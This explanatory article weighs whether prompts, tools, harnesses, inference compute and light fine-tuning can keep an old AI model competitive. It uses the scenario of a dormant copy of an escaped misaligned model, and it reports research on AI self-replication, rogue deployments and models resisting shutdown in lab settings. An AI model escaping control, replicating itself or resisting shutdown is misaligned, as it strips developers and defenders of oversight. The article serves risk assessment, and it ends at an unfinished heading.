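# How much an old AI model can be upgraded after training, and whether that offsets its obsolescence

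## The question: can an old model catch up without being retrained?

Once developers finish training a large AI model, such as those behind chatbots and coding assistants, the model is a fixed file of numbers. But its performance also depends on the instructions people give it, the software they run it in, the computation they let it use on a task, and any small amount of further training. Engineers keep improving all four, and an improvement from one year often works on a model from the year before. An old model can therefore become more capable long after its original training ended, even as newer models overtake it.

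In AI safety, the question comes up about misaligned models, which tend to act against the intentions of their developers, their users or society at large. Suppose one escapes from its developer and people shut it down, but a copy survives on a disk. Five years later, someone runs that copy with every upgrade then available. Is it more or less dangerous than it was the first time?

### One task, from training to answer

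Suppose a family asks an AI system to plan a week's train holiday through three cities on a fixed budget. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, uses trip planning to explain what happens when somebody runs a model. The example also works for the earlier stages.

A model's weights are the numbers that set the strength of the connections between the nodes of its neural network. A computer splits the family's request into tokens (units of text, each roughly three quarters of an English word) and passes them through the network, which generates the itinerary one token at a time. Everything the model has learned about geography, railways and hotel prices is in the weights, so copying the weights copies the model.

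Pre-training put most of this information in the weights. In this stage, which uses more computation than any other, developers run billions or trillions of examples of text and other data through the network and adjust the weights as they go. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The weights come to reflect the fact that Lyon lies between Paris and Marseille, but not the existence of a railway line that opened after the developers collected their data. The stage produces a base model, which may respond to the family's request by continuing the text with more requests of the same kind instead of answering it.

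Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller scale, and it changes the model's weights. Developers might train the base model on a few thousand good itineraries, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that pass a program's checks. For example, a program could reward a plan if every connection on it exists and the total cost stays within budget. Developers also use this kind of training to make models write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before they answer.

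The harness is ordinary software around the model. When the model outputs a request for a timetable search, the harness runs the search and adds the result to the model's input, repeating this until the plan is finished. It may also store notes and do arithmetic. Bengio and colleagues make the same distinction between GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that joins several models to a chat interface, web access and filters. Adding a search tool gets the new railway line into the family's itinerary without changing the model's weights.

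Inference compute is the computation a model uses to do a task. A quick answer to a holiday-planning request might take 500 tokens. The same model could use 50,000 to draft a route, check each connection and price an alternative, or to write twenty complete plans so that the harness can keep the cheapest one that works. More tokens do not guarantee a better plan, since chains of thought can be repetitive or unproductive.

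Post-training enhancements are anything that raises a model's performance after the original training run, such as a better-worded prompt, a better harness, more inference compute or more fine-tuning. The term is a little confusing because developers also use "post-training" for the fine-tuning they do before release. A model released in 2026 already includes a good deal of enhancement, and an assessor who also counts that enhancement as a future upgrade is counting it twice.

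### Two senses of "frozen"

People who discuss upgrades to old models tend to call such a model "frozen", but they use the word in two senses. In the strict sense, none of the model's weights change, so any improvement has to come from its prompts, tools, harness and inference compute. The loose sense allows light further training, but not a repeat of the original large training run.

The loose sense has no sharp boundary. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reports that fine-tuning typically costs less than 1 percent as much as the original training. It seems fair to call the result the same model at that cost, but not at 30 percent. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, makes the boundary even harder to draw. Bengio and colleagues mention cases in which about 1,000 examples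 from a leading model were enough to produce a highly capable student model. An old model fine-tuned on the outputs of one five years newer has not exactly caught up on its own, though someone assessing its danger may not care how it improved.

The distinction matters because the evidence for the two senses comes from different experiments. Studies of strictly frozen models hold the weights constant and vary what surrounds them, while studies of fine-tuning change the weights. Many of the best-known gains mix the two, sometimes without much notice. Davidson and colleagues' example of an enhancement is fine-tuning a system to use a web browser, which sounds like adding a tool but in part changes the weights. Long chains of thought raise a similar problem. Giving a model more tokens leaves the weights alone, but much of the benefit in recent systems depends on earlier training in step-by-step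 reasoning. A model without that training may get far less out of the same 50,000 tokens. Applying results from models with that training to an older, strictly frozen model will therefore probably overstate what the older model can do.

### The dormant copy

In this scenario, a company trains a model that turns out to be misaligned. A copy of its weights gets out of the company's control and runs for a while on computers elsewhere. Governments, companies and security teams (the defenders) find the running copies and switch them off, but they miss one file containing the weights. Because nobody is running it, the model makes no plans and gathers no information as years pass. Then a person or another AI system loads the file onto suitable hardware and starts the model.

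The file's survival is the most plausible part of this scenario. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) argues that governments should act early if they want to keep the option of restraining AI development, partly because nobody knows how to prove that every copy of a model has been deleted. Ordinary training spreads copies of the weights over many chips and saves many intermediate versions, so even a developer who had deleted everything might be unable to convince anyone else. The weights of the largest openly downloadable models take up about one terabyte and fit on a portable drive. Running a model also takes far less hardware than training it. By Barnett's figures, a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a single cluster of a few chips to run.

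A dormant copy could exist because a model escaped, a thief took the weights, or a developer published them and later regretted it. The question about upgrades is the same in each case, though the copy may behave differently once it is running.

### How far present systems are from this

The full scenario is hypothetical, and experts disagree widely about how likely such a loss of control is. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but not enough to escape human control. Models had shown that they could keep operating despite attempts to shut them down, but only in certain laboratory settings. They could not reliably complete key steps of self-replication, such as passing the identity checks required to rent cloud computers.

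Part of that judgement was soon out of date. In May 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues) reported that language models in a laboratory could copy weights and harness to other machines and start working replicas without human help. The outside experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were interested but not especially alarmed. The researchers had told the models to replicate and given them deliberately weak targets. Moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would also probably attract attention.

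Evidence from inside the AI companies supports a similar middle position. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that AI agents (models that a harness lets act on their own over many steps) plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. The agents could finish some software projects that take human experts weeks, where progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and reasoning about an adversary, the skills an escaped model would need most. Outside artificial scenarios, METR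 knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, Anthropic said in October that small models could manage the separate steps of replication but struggled with the whole sequence. It projected that they would replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate. That is one company's extrapolation, and it concerns small models rather than the strongest ones. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic warns AI could soon self-replicate across everyday smart devices* quotes the company's advice to "prepare to deal with a world where they are here to stay".

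All of this concerns whether a model could escape and keep running. A dormant copy needs much less, since a file on a disk does not have to evade anyone, and a person can restart it even if the model cannot self-replicate. Doubts about present-day models' ability to replicate are therefore a reason to think escape is less likely, but they don't show how capable an old copy would be once it was running again.

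### Two arguments that pull apart

One line of thought is reassuring. It runs:

1. Weights do not change in storage, so a stored copy has the same weights on the day somebody restarts it as on the day the last running copy stopped.
2. Developers go on training stronger models in the meantime, and defenders use them.
3. How dangerous a rogue model is depends on its ability relative to the defenders who would stop it.
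4. Therefore a dormant copy grows less dangerous every year.

The other is alarming:

1. What a model can do depends on its weights together with its prompts, tools, harness, inference compute and any light further training.
2. People keep inventing better versions of all of these, and many of the inventions work on weights that already exist.
3. The inventions are cheap next to training a new model, and a wide range of people can apply them.
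4. Therefore a dormant copy is stronger when somebody restarts it than it was when it stopped.

There is decent evidence both that rival models improve and that upgrades help old ones. There is little doubt that rivals improve, but their speed is uncertain. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Over five years, that compounds to a factor of about 240 at the low end and almost 780 million at the high end. The high figure should not be taken literally, but the range shows how uncertain the size of the effect is. Davidson and colleagues reviewed published upgrades of five types: tool use, prompting methods, scaffolding (another word for building a harness), selection among several candidate solutions, and data generation. Most raised benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in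 training computation would have, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would have. The survey dates from 2023 and involved no new experiments, so it cannot establish how much many later upgrades combined would improve one old model.

The two conclusions don't contradict each other, because the reassuring one is about relative danger and the alarming one is about absolute ability. A copy could easily be more capable than it has ever been while falling further behind newer models.

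As an invented example, suppose the copy of the old model starts at 100 on some scale of ability, level with the defenders' models at the time, and five years of upgrades bring it to 140. The defenders' newest model scores 200 as trained, and if the same upgrades add 40 points there too, it reaches 240. The copy has gained 40 points but is now 100 behind. If the new model's developers had already trained most of those abilities into it, the upgrades might add only 10 points, and the gap would shrink to 70. If the new model is instead better at using tools and long chains of thought, and gains 80, the gap would grow to 140. To offset obsolescence completely, the upgrades would have to add 100 points more to the old model than to the new one. The alarming argument includes no reason to expect that, so it doesn't show that the copy has become more dangerous to defenders who have kept up.

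The reassuring argument also rests on a questionable premise, that danger is always relative. Some harms may depend on whether a model can do a certain thing at all. If helping someone carry out a catastrophic act takes a score of 120, the upgraded copy can help where the original could not, and a defender with a score of 240 might not be able to prevent it. Barnett uses "catastrophically dangerous" in this absolute sense, and expressly includes models that are harmless now but that someone could modify to be harmful.

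### What an assessor has to work out

Neither argument can be settled in the abstract, because each depends on how large the effects are. To decide between them for a particular model, an assessor has to follow several steps in order, since each relies on the one before.

1. Fix the baseline and the unit. The assessor has to say which enhancements the model already had when it went into storage, and choose a measure that can express both an upgrade and a year of progress, such as the growth in training computation that would have had the same effect.
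2. Size each kind of upgrade separately, starting with those that leave the weights alone (prompts, tools, harness, inference compute) and going on to fine-tuning, so that the strict and the loose sense of "frozen" get separate answers.
3. Size them together. A better harness and a larger token budget may fix the same mistakes, in which case adding up their separate gains gives too high a total. They may also depend on each other, and then the sum is too low.
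4. Ask what the upgrade requires. Somebody has to supply hardware, data and skill, and has to have a reason to spend them on an old model when newer ones may be available.
5. Compare the upgraded copy with the defenders of the year in which somebody restarts it, who have newer models and can apply the same upgrades to them, and check separately for harms that do not depend on outmatching anyone.

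## Choosing a baseline and a unit of measurement

The measured gain from an upgrade varies several times over with the choice of baseline and unit. GPT-J, a small language model from 2021, scores 7.5 percent on a set of arithmetic word problems. In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned it to call a calculator and other tools, and its score rose to 40.4 percent. With the tools switched off, the fine-tuned model still scored 14.8 percent, probably because the fine-tuning examples contained so many worked calculations. The calculator itself therefore added 26 points of the 33-point gain, if the baseline is the fine-tuned model without tools.

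Ratios give different but equally correct descriptions of the same experiment. The final score is more than five times GPT-J's, but less than three times that of the fine-tuned model without tools. It would also be correct to say that the upgrade helped more than a twentyfold increase in training computation, since GPT-3, a far larger model, scores only 14 percent.

The natural baseline for a dormant copy is what the model could do when it went into storage, but the unit of measurement is harder to choose.

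### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson and colleagues proposed a unit for comparing upgrades in their 2023 survey. Five points on one test may represent much more improvement than five points on another, so they converted every improvement into training computation, which raises scores on most tests fairly predictably. Their compute-equivalent gain has a four-step definition:

1. Train a model with an amount of computation C, and measure its performance p without the enhancement.
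2. Measure the performance p* of a model trained with the same C, this time with the enhancement.
3. Estimate C′, the training computation that a model without the enhancement would need to reach p*.
4. The gain is C′/C.

A gain of 5 means the enhancement improved the score as much as using five times as much training computation would have, and a gain of 1 means it did not improve the score. The definition assumes that developers divided each training budget sensibly between model size and the amount of data, so that C is the least computation that achieves p.

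The third step is the difficult one because training extra models just to find C′ would be very expensive. Davidson and colleagues mostly searched published results for cases where a small model with the enhancement beat a larger model without it. The larger model's training budget divided by the smaller model's is then a lower bound on the gain.

Toolformer, the tool-using version of GPT-J, shows how this works. It has 6.7 billion parameters (another word for weights), and GPT-J took about 1.5 × 10²² arithmetic operations to train. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations. Toolformer outscored GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates, so on those tests

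gain > (3.1 × 10²³) / (1.5 × 10²²) ≈ 20.

Fine-tuning GPT-J to produce Toolformer took about 10¹⁹ operations, or roughly 0.1 percent of GPT-J's original training computation. The gain from this upgrade, expressed as a multiple of training computation, depends almost entirely on the test. On general question answering, Toolformer lost to GPT-3 but beat OPT, a 66-billion-parameter model trained with about seven times GPT-J's computation, so the gain was above 7. On questions in other languages, where Toolformer could call a translator, it did not improve significantly on GPT-J, so the gain was about 1.

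Davidson and colleagues went through fourteen enhancements in this way. Some of their estimates are:

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost (share of original training) | Inference cost (multiple of the original) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer (several tools) | over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | about 0.1% | 1 |
| A few solved examples in the prompt | over 26 on one group of tests, about 2 on some others | none | 5 to 50 |
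| Chain-of-thought prompting | over 9 on several tests | none | about 10 |
| LATS, an agent harness that searches over possible actions | over 10 on a coding test | none | about 80 |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 solutions | over 26 on a maths test | about 0.05% | 200 |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | about 5 on science tests, over 67 on maths tests | about 10% | 1 |
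| InstructGPT (fine-tuning to follow instructions) | over 3,900 on following instructions, none on many other tests | about 0.3% | 1 |

In a shorter summary of the work, Davidson and colleagues put the typical gain at 5 to 30. The cost per task ranges from no increase to 100 times the original or more. These figures exclude human labour, which can be considerable. One enhancement in the survey relied on people judging 800,000 steps of mathematical reasoning, which would take more than a thousand hours even at five seconds a step.

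### Why the largest figures mislead

The figure of 3,900 comes from multiplying two results for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI fine-tuned on examples of people following instructions and then trained by reinforcement learning on human preferences. Human raters compared its answers with those of other models. Fine-tuning improved the ratings more than a 30-fold increase in model size would, and reinforcement learning then improved them more than a 130-fold increase would.

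But the reinforcement learning had optimised for exactly this measure, raters' preferences. Making the raw model 130 times larger also raised its score only slightly, and helped less than giving it a better prompt. When more training barely raises a score, even a modest improvement is equivalent to an enormous amount of computation.

One test in the Toolformer results is an even clearer case. It asks questions such as what day of the week it was 30 days ago. GPT-J scores 3.9 percent, OPT 1.3 and GPT-3 0.8, while Toolformer, which can look at a calendar, scores 27.3. A model can't learn today's date from old text, however much it trains on. There is therefore no C′ to estimate, and "over 20" is true but doesn't show how useful the calendar is for anything else.

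Badly trained comparison models also distort the estimates. The estimate for chain-of-thought prompting comes from PaLM, a family of Google models whose largest member was trained on too little data for its size. Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with newer models and got gains of only 1.2 to 2 on seven of eight tests. On the eighth, a chain of thought raised the larger model's score by more than 10 points, but the calculated gain was 0.05, which would imply that it did serious harm. The conversion failed because, without a chain of thought, the larger model did worse than the smaller one.

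Davidson and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. The papers they relied on may have reported the tests that made each method look best. For two enhancements, including Toolformer, the large and small models came from different families, so differences in design or data could explain part of the gain. A calculator helps only with arithmetic, whereas more training tends to help with nearly everything, so a small model with a gain of 20 on one test is not equivalent to a model with 20 times the training. The researchers suspected that combining several enhancements gives much less than the product of their separate gains, but they had too little data to estimate how much less.

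No figure was given for many harnesses, because a bare model cannot browse the web or run code, however large it is. There is therefore no larger bare model to compare with a smaller one that can do these things. The missing figures make it harder to assess a rogue agent, whose abilities would depend heavily on its harness.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper on AI regulation, suggests that regulators use the unit to set a safety buffer by treating a model as if it had been trained with more computation than it was. It also argues that enhancements are unlikely to let a model catch up with others trained on orders of magnitude more computation. The paper cites Davidson and colleagues for this, which is a little odd because their estimates reach one or two orders of magnitude. The claim and the estimates are compatible if the large gains are narrow, so that an old model can match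 its successors at arithmetic but not in general. That seems likely, but the citation adds no new evidence for it.

### What later work changed

The survey describes upgrades to models of the GPT-3 and GPT-4 generations. Developers now include many of these upgrades in ordinary releases, so the survey's figures are better read as past gains than as gains still available. *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, published in mid-2025 by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, is the most useful later comparison. It examines reasoning training, the reinforcement learning that teaches models to work through long chains of thought.

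Epoch AI fitted a curve relating training computation to test scores for OpenAI's non-reasoning models. It then used the curve to estimate how much training computation GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, the first reasoning model, which was probably built from GPT-4o. On a test of PhD-level science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much. Across other tests and pairs of models, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times as much, with a central value of about 10.

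This is similar in size to many gains in the 2023 survey, but the improvement was much broader. Only about 10 percent of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed essentially no gain, including a test of identifying where a photograph was taken. The largest gains were in areas like mathematics, where a program can easily check an answer.

The estimate has weaknesses too. Nobody outside the companies knows for certain which models share a base, so Epoch AI had to guess. Reasoning models also write far more tokens, so part of the gain comes from inference compute rather than the new weights. Still, the estimate is decent evidence that one large, fairly general upgrade to existing models appeared after the survey, and the survey's list would not have predicted it.

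### An attempt to forecast the gains

In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Lifland, Becker and Campos (2024) tried to turn the published gains into a yearly rate. They did this for SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI risks, with openly released and stolen models in mind. They wanted to know how well a model from one year performs with the enhancements of later years, which is almost exactly what an assessor of a dormant copy wants to know.

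They first reduced each gain to estimate its value on a hypothetical average task. For example, they cut the gain from a web-browsing upgrade from about 20 on question answering to 8, because it helped with only about two of the five kinds of task they considered most important. They then guessed how well each upgrade would combine with earlier ones of the same type. Toolformer, with a gain of 7, overlapped with older tools that had a combined gain of 9, so they raised the 7 to the power of 0.3 before multiplying, which gave a total gain for tools of 9 × 7^0.3 ≈ 16.

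Finally they combined five categories (tools, prompts, harnesses, choice among solutions, and fine-tuning data). They ranked the categories from largest to smallest and discounted each one more heavily than the one above it:

total gain = C₀ × C₁^0.6 × C₂^0.36 × C₃^0.216 × C₄^0.13

By October 2023 the five category totals were 169, 161, 45, 44 and 16. Multiplying them gives about 860 million, while the formula gives about 45,000. The difference is entirely due to a discount chosen by judgement.

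Their best-fitting trend was a tenfold increase in the total gain every year. They used an exponent of 0.6, but considered values from 0.3 to 0.8 defensible, and these gave yearly increases of fourfold to fortyfold. They asked readers not to take the number too seriously and called for experiments instead.

Lifland and colleagues recommended that future work concentrate on raw performance, especially over long periods, and there are good reasons to do so. Researchers had tested the upgrades on many different models, so the trend does not describe any single set of weights. Lifland and colleagues also thought it practically impossible for any enhancement to make GPT-2, a model from 2019, as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming, which would cap the gain on that task below 10,000. Yet their formula already gives 45,000 for an average task in 2023, and five more years of tenfold annual growth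 would multiply that by 100,000. These figures don't strictly contradict each other, because the tasks are different, but the trend clearly can't be extended over the years that a dormant copy might spend in storage.

### METR's experiment on GPT-4

In 2024 METR improved a single model, GPT-4, in stages and tested it on the same tasks at every stage. The survey lacked an experiment of this kind.

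The 195 tasks fell into 12 families. Agents had to repair faulty servers, build a simple web service, copy the behaviour of a small game, or keep a program running while another program tried to shut it down. Other tasks involved difficult science questions and rough numerical estimates. Question answering and reasoning made up about 60 percent of the total weight. METR had not used any of the tasks while developing its agents. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens on a task, by which point scores had stopped rising.

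The series of agents went as follows:

1. Raw GPT-4, straight from pre-training, in a basic harness that let it run commands and Python code. METR added an example of how an agent behaves to the prompt.
2. GPT-4 as OpenAI released it in March 2023, in the same harness.
3. OpenAI's updated version of June 2023, again in the same harness.
4. The June version in a harness that used OpenAI's own format for chat and tool calls.
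5. The same model with extra tools for structured reasoning, editing files, browsing and handling images, and with adjusted prompts.
6. The same again, but proposing eight possible actions at every step. A fine-tuned copy of the model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, chose among them.

Raw GPT-4 succeeded on 5 percent of the tasks (plus or minus 2 points). The June version, in the same basic harness, reached 30 percent (plus or minus 6). METR notes that this improvement was about as large as the one from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its best harness. All of METR's own work then raised the score to 38 percent (plus or minus 6), but this difference was not statistically significant. The data are consistent with no effect from METR's work, or with a real gain somewhat larger than 8 points.

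The experiment also showed that a more elaborate harness can be worse. AutoGPT and an implementation of ReAct, two open-source agents popular at the time, did noticeably worse than METR's basic harness with the same model.

METR listed reasons its estimates may be too high. It chose tasks whose difficulty suited these agents, which tends to exaggerate the differences between them. It also spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so 5 percent probably understates what raw GPT-4 could do.

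Other limits of the study suggest that larger gains are possible. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, which offered a restricted form of training, and someone with the weights might do considerably better. METR also did not try several obvious techniques. The tasks did not specifically test dangerous abilities, which OpenAI may have put less effort into improving, leaving more room for gains there. METR concluded that dramatically improving a competently fine-tuned agent is probably not easy, though it still expected substantial room for improvement.

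### Which baseline fits a dormant copy?

The same final agent scores 33 points higher than raw GPT-4 but only 8 points higher than the version OpenAI had already fine-tuned. Only the smaller number is relevant to upgrading a finished model, since the larger one includes the gain from OpenAI's own fine-tuning.

The 2023 survey hints at the same pattern. Many of its largest gains were measured against raw models, including the original GPT-3 before it was trained to follow instructions. Two smaller gains, about 8 from a better method of checking mathematical solutions and about 6 from improvements to a coding system, were measured on top of earlier enhancements. Two cases on different tests don't prove much, but they agree with METR's result.

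A model that escaped on its own would almost certainly be fine-tuned, since raw GPT-4 could barely function as an agent. The 8-point result is therefore more relevant to that case. A thief might instead have taken a raw model or an intermediate version. That copy could improve much more, but much of the improvement would only bring it to the level other models had reached at release years before.

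However, "competently fine-tuned" means competent by the standards of the time. OpenAI's work on GPT-4 was good by the standards of 2023, and METR found little more to gain with the methods it had. About a year later, reasoning training produced gains of around tenfold on a model of the next generation. A model stored in 2026 would already include reasoning training, so nobody could add that gain again, but by the standards of 2031 its fine-tuning might look as incomplete as GPT-4's does now. METR's result is good evidence of how much known methods could add to a finished model, but much weaker evidence of how much methods not yet invented could add.

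### Other units

Percentage points need no conversion, and METR's experiment would be hard to report in any other unit. But a ten-point gain does not represent the same amount of progress on every set of tasks. On much harder tasks, both raw and fine-tuned GPT-4 would have scored close to zero, and OpenAI's work would have appeared useless. METR's *Autonomy Evals Guide* acknowledges that the difficulty of its tasks may have suited the best GPT-4 agents too closely. In a talk, *METR Updates & Research Directions*, METR's Beth Barnes said she wanted a scale with "evenly spaced" ticks. An evaluator could use such a scale to measure how much improvement a certain amount of effort produces and set a safety margin to match.

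METR's time horizon comes closer to that. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR runs each model about eight times on software and research tasks, and rates each task by how long it takes a skilled person. It then fits a curve to the results to find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. An hour means the same thing for an old model and a new one, and METR can measure an agent together with its harness, which compute-equivalent gain handles badly.

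Comparing an old measurement with a new one can be misleading. In January 2026 METR expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and recalculated the time horizons of 14 models. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell 57 percent, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose 55 percent, from 138 minutes to 214. Neither model's weights had changed. Most of the difference came from the new tasks and random variation, and a smaller part came from the new software METR used to run the tests. An assessor who compared GPT-5's old and new figures could easily have attributed the 55 percent gain to an upgrade.

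To avoid this, the assessor runs the old configuration again, testing the model as stored and as upgraded on the same tasks at the same time. This can be hard with old models. METR did not re-test GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, partly because doing so would have required significant changes to the harness that handles tool calls.

Even a careful comparison may be too imprecise to detect a modest upgrade. METR estimates the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, at 320 minutes, with a 95 percent interval from 170 to 729. Having too few tasks can also distort the curve. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the method, points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed all six tasks in the two-to-four-hour range, most of which were cybersecurity contests. A little training on such contests could have raised the model's time horizon without making it better at long tasks in general.

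Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes a statistical model that combines nearly 40 benchmarks, so the index doesn't depend on a single set of tasks. The statistical model estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each AI model's capability from the same data. The index can therefore place AI models on one scale even if nobody has tested them on the same benchmarks, which makes it good for comparing a stored copy of an old model with models released years later.

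It is less good at measuring the upgrade itself. A tool that transforms one ability may hardly move an average over 40 benchmarks, even if it makes the model more dangerous. If an assessor has results from only a few benchmarks, a narrow upgrade could instead raise the estimate too much. The scores are also uncertain by a few points. Epoch AI gives o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, a score of 136.6 with a 90 percent interval from 133 to 138. The best score has been rising by about 14 points a year, so that interval covers roughly four months of progress.

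The choice of unit can change the shape of the trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compared four measures of progress since 2023. Three of them, including the index and the time horizon, showed strong evidence of acceleration, but the fourth did not. The best description of those three was a sudden jump when reasoning models arrived, followed by growth two to three times as fast as that of non-reasoning models. An old model given reasoning training might share in the jump, but these measurements give no reason to expect it to keep pace with the faster growth afterwards, which came from a succession of newer models.

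Compute-equivalent gain remains useful for short comparisons on tests where larger models reliably do better. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* uses a similar measure, "effective compute", to discuss how quickly AI companies might progress. Effective compute is the increase in scale that would match a given performance without any innovation, and it can include better pre-training methods as well as later enhancements. A dormant copy gets no benefit from better pre-training, so a forecast of growth in effective compute can't be used to predict how much upgrades will add to that copy.

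## Better prompts, tools and harnesses

The cheapest way to upgrade an old model is to change its prompt. The best-known example is chain-of-thought prompting, which Jason Wei and colleagues at Google described in January 2022 in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. At the time, prompts often contained a few questions with their answers, followed by a new question. Wei and colleagues added the working to eight such examples, and the model then wrote out its own working before answering. On a set of school-level arithmetic word problems, this raised the largest PaLM model's score from 17.9 percent to 56.9 percent, and a fine-tuned GPT-3's from 15.6 percent to 46.9 percent.

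That May, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues found that the examples weren't necessary. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, they added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, and the fine-tuned GPT-3's accuracy on the same problems rose from 10.4 to 40.7 percent. They used a model OpenAI had already released and did not change its weights.

In Wei's tests, models with fewer than about 100 billion parameters mostly wrote fluent but illogical reasoning steps, and some did worse than when they answered directly. A model stored in 2026 would already have most of this upgrade from its reasoning training. Nobody knows how many equally simple tricks are still undiscovered.

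### The agent loop

Engineers now put much of their effort into harnesses. An agent that has to fix a bug in a program, for example, works in a loop:

1. The harness assembles a prompt from the bug report, some general instructions and a description of the available tools, including the format for calling each one.
2. The model outputs text that contains a tool call, such as a request to open a file.
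3. The harness checks the format of the call and runs it.
4. The harness adds the result to the prompt, whether that is the contents of the file or an error message.
5. If the prompt is getting too long for the model's context window (the most text it can take in at once), the harness trims it, perhaps by replacing old results with a summary.
6. The harness sends the new prompt to the model, and the loop repeats until the model declares the task finished or the run reaches a limit on steps, time or cost.

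The model retains nothing from one step to the next except what the harness puts in the prompt or saves where the model can look it up. If the harness trims the wrong text from the prompt, the model may lose a detail of a bug report that it needs an hour later. An editing tool lets the model change one line without rewriting the whole file. A final check can catch the model claiming success when the file it was supposed to create doesn't exist.

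A small difference between harnesses can decide whether a task succeeds. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes two attempts by Kimi K3, a Chinese model, to move a block of text in an image. In both, the model sent a script to an image editor but left out the command that closes the program, so the editor waited indefinitely. One harness, PI, had no default time limit on commands, so the run was stuck until the task's 40-minute deadline and failed. Another, openJiuwen, stopped the command after 300 seconds and reported a timeout. The model then identified the missing command, found that the editor had already saved the image, and passed the task in 11 minutes.

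A simpler harness can work better. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects published results in which the harness changed but the model stayed the same. In one, the software company Vercel cut an agent's tools from fifteen to two, and the agent's success rate rose from 80 to 100 percent.

### Ten models in two harnesses

Most published results mix the effects of models, harnesses and tasks. Hu, Zhang and colleagues tried to separate them in *Beyond the Model* (September 2026). They chose five models from Alibaba's Qwen family and five from DeepSeek, ranging from weaker to stronger within each family. Comparing models within a family reduces the influence of differences between developers.

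Every model ran in two harnesses. mini-SWE-agent is a very simple loop in which the model runs commands in a terminal. OpenCode is a finished product with more elaborate support for using tools, working with files and managing context.

The tasks came from three benchmarks, which made 60 combinations in all:

- **SWE-bench Pro** has agents repair reported faults in existing software. Hu and colleagues used a random sample of 300 tasks.
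- **ProgramBench** has them rebuild a whole program from scratch. The agent can run a finished copy to see how it behaves, and may have to write tens of thousands of lines of code. The sample had 70 tasks.
- **GitTaskBench** has 54 practical jobs in which the agent has to work out what the goal requires and make use of existing code.

On fault repair, OpenCode helped the weaker Qwen models most. Its advantage over the simple loop fell from about 6 points for Qwen3-Max to 2.67 for Qwen3.7-Max, or from about 18 extra repairs to 8. These counts are small, so the trend would not be very reliable on its own.

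Results from the public leaderboard of a related benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, show the same pattern. Hu and colleagues compared other harnesses' scores there with those of mini-SWE-agent. The OpenHands harness added 13.6 points to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score but only 5.5 to that of its successor, Claude 4 Sonnet. SWE-agent added 9.6 points for the older model and 4.1 for the newer one.

On the leaderboard, the harness can also affect how far an old model trails a new one. In the simple loop, Claude 4 Sonnet scored 64.9 percent and the older model 52.8, a gap of 12 points. In OpenHands the gap was only 4 points. The older model scored 66.4 percent in OpenHands, slightly more than the newer one scored in the simple loop. The better harness therefore made up for a model generation, but only if the newer model didn't use it too.

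The DeepSeek models followed a different pattern on fault repair. The original DeepSeek-R1, one of the weaker models, gained little from OpenCode, and the middle models gained more. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest, also gained little, scoring 34.3 percent with OpenCode and 33.7 percent without it. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model needs some minimum ability to use a complex harness, but that a strong enough model can solve many of the tasks without one.

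This is plausible, but R1 is only one model. It averaged 9 steps per task in OpenCode, about half as many as in the simple loop, while the later V3.1 averaged 75. R1 may have lacked general ability, or it may have had too little training in tool use. DeepSeek built it mainly for reasoning and added tool calling in a later update. The two explanations would have different implications for a large old model that reasons well but was never trained to call tools.

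On the more open-ended benchmarks, stronger models gained more. On ProgramBench, only Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro consistently did better with OpenCode. On GitTaskBench, the gains started with older models, Qwen3.6-Max and DeepSeek-V3.1. Hu and colleagues think fault repair may be unusual because its steps are fairly fixed and developers may have trained recent models specifically for it.

A better harness can therefore narrow the gap between an old model and a new one on familiar, routine tasks and widen it on open-ended ones. Evading defenders for months would be much closer to an open-ended task than to repairing a reported fault, so the result for open-ended tasks is probably the better guide to how a better harness would affect a dormant copy. However, Hu and colleagues ran the models in "non-thinking" mode, and the pattern may differ when models reason at length before acting.

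### Which parts of a harness help

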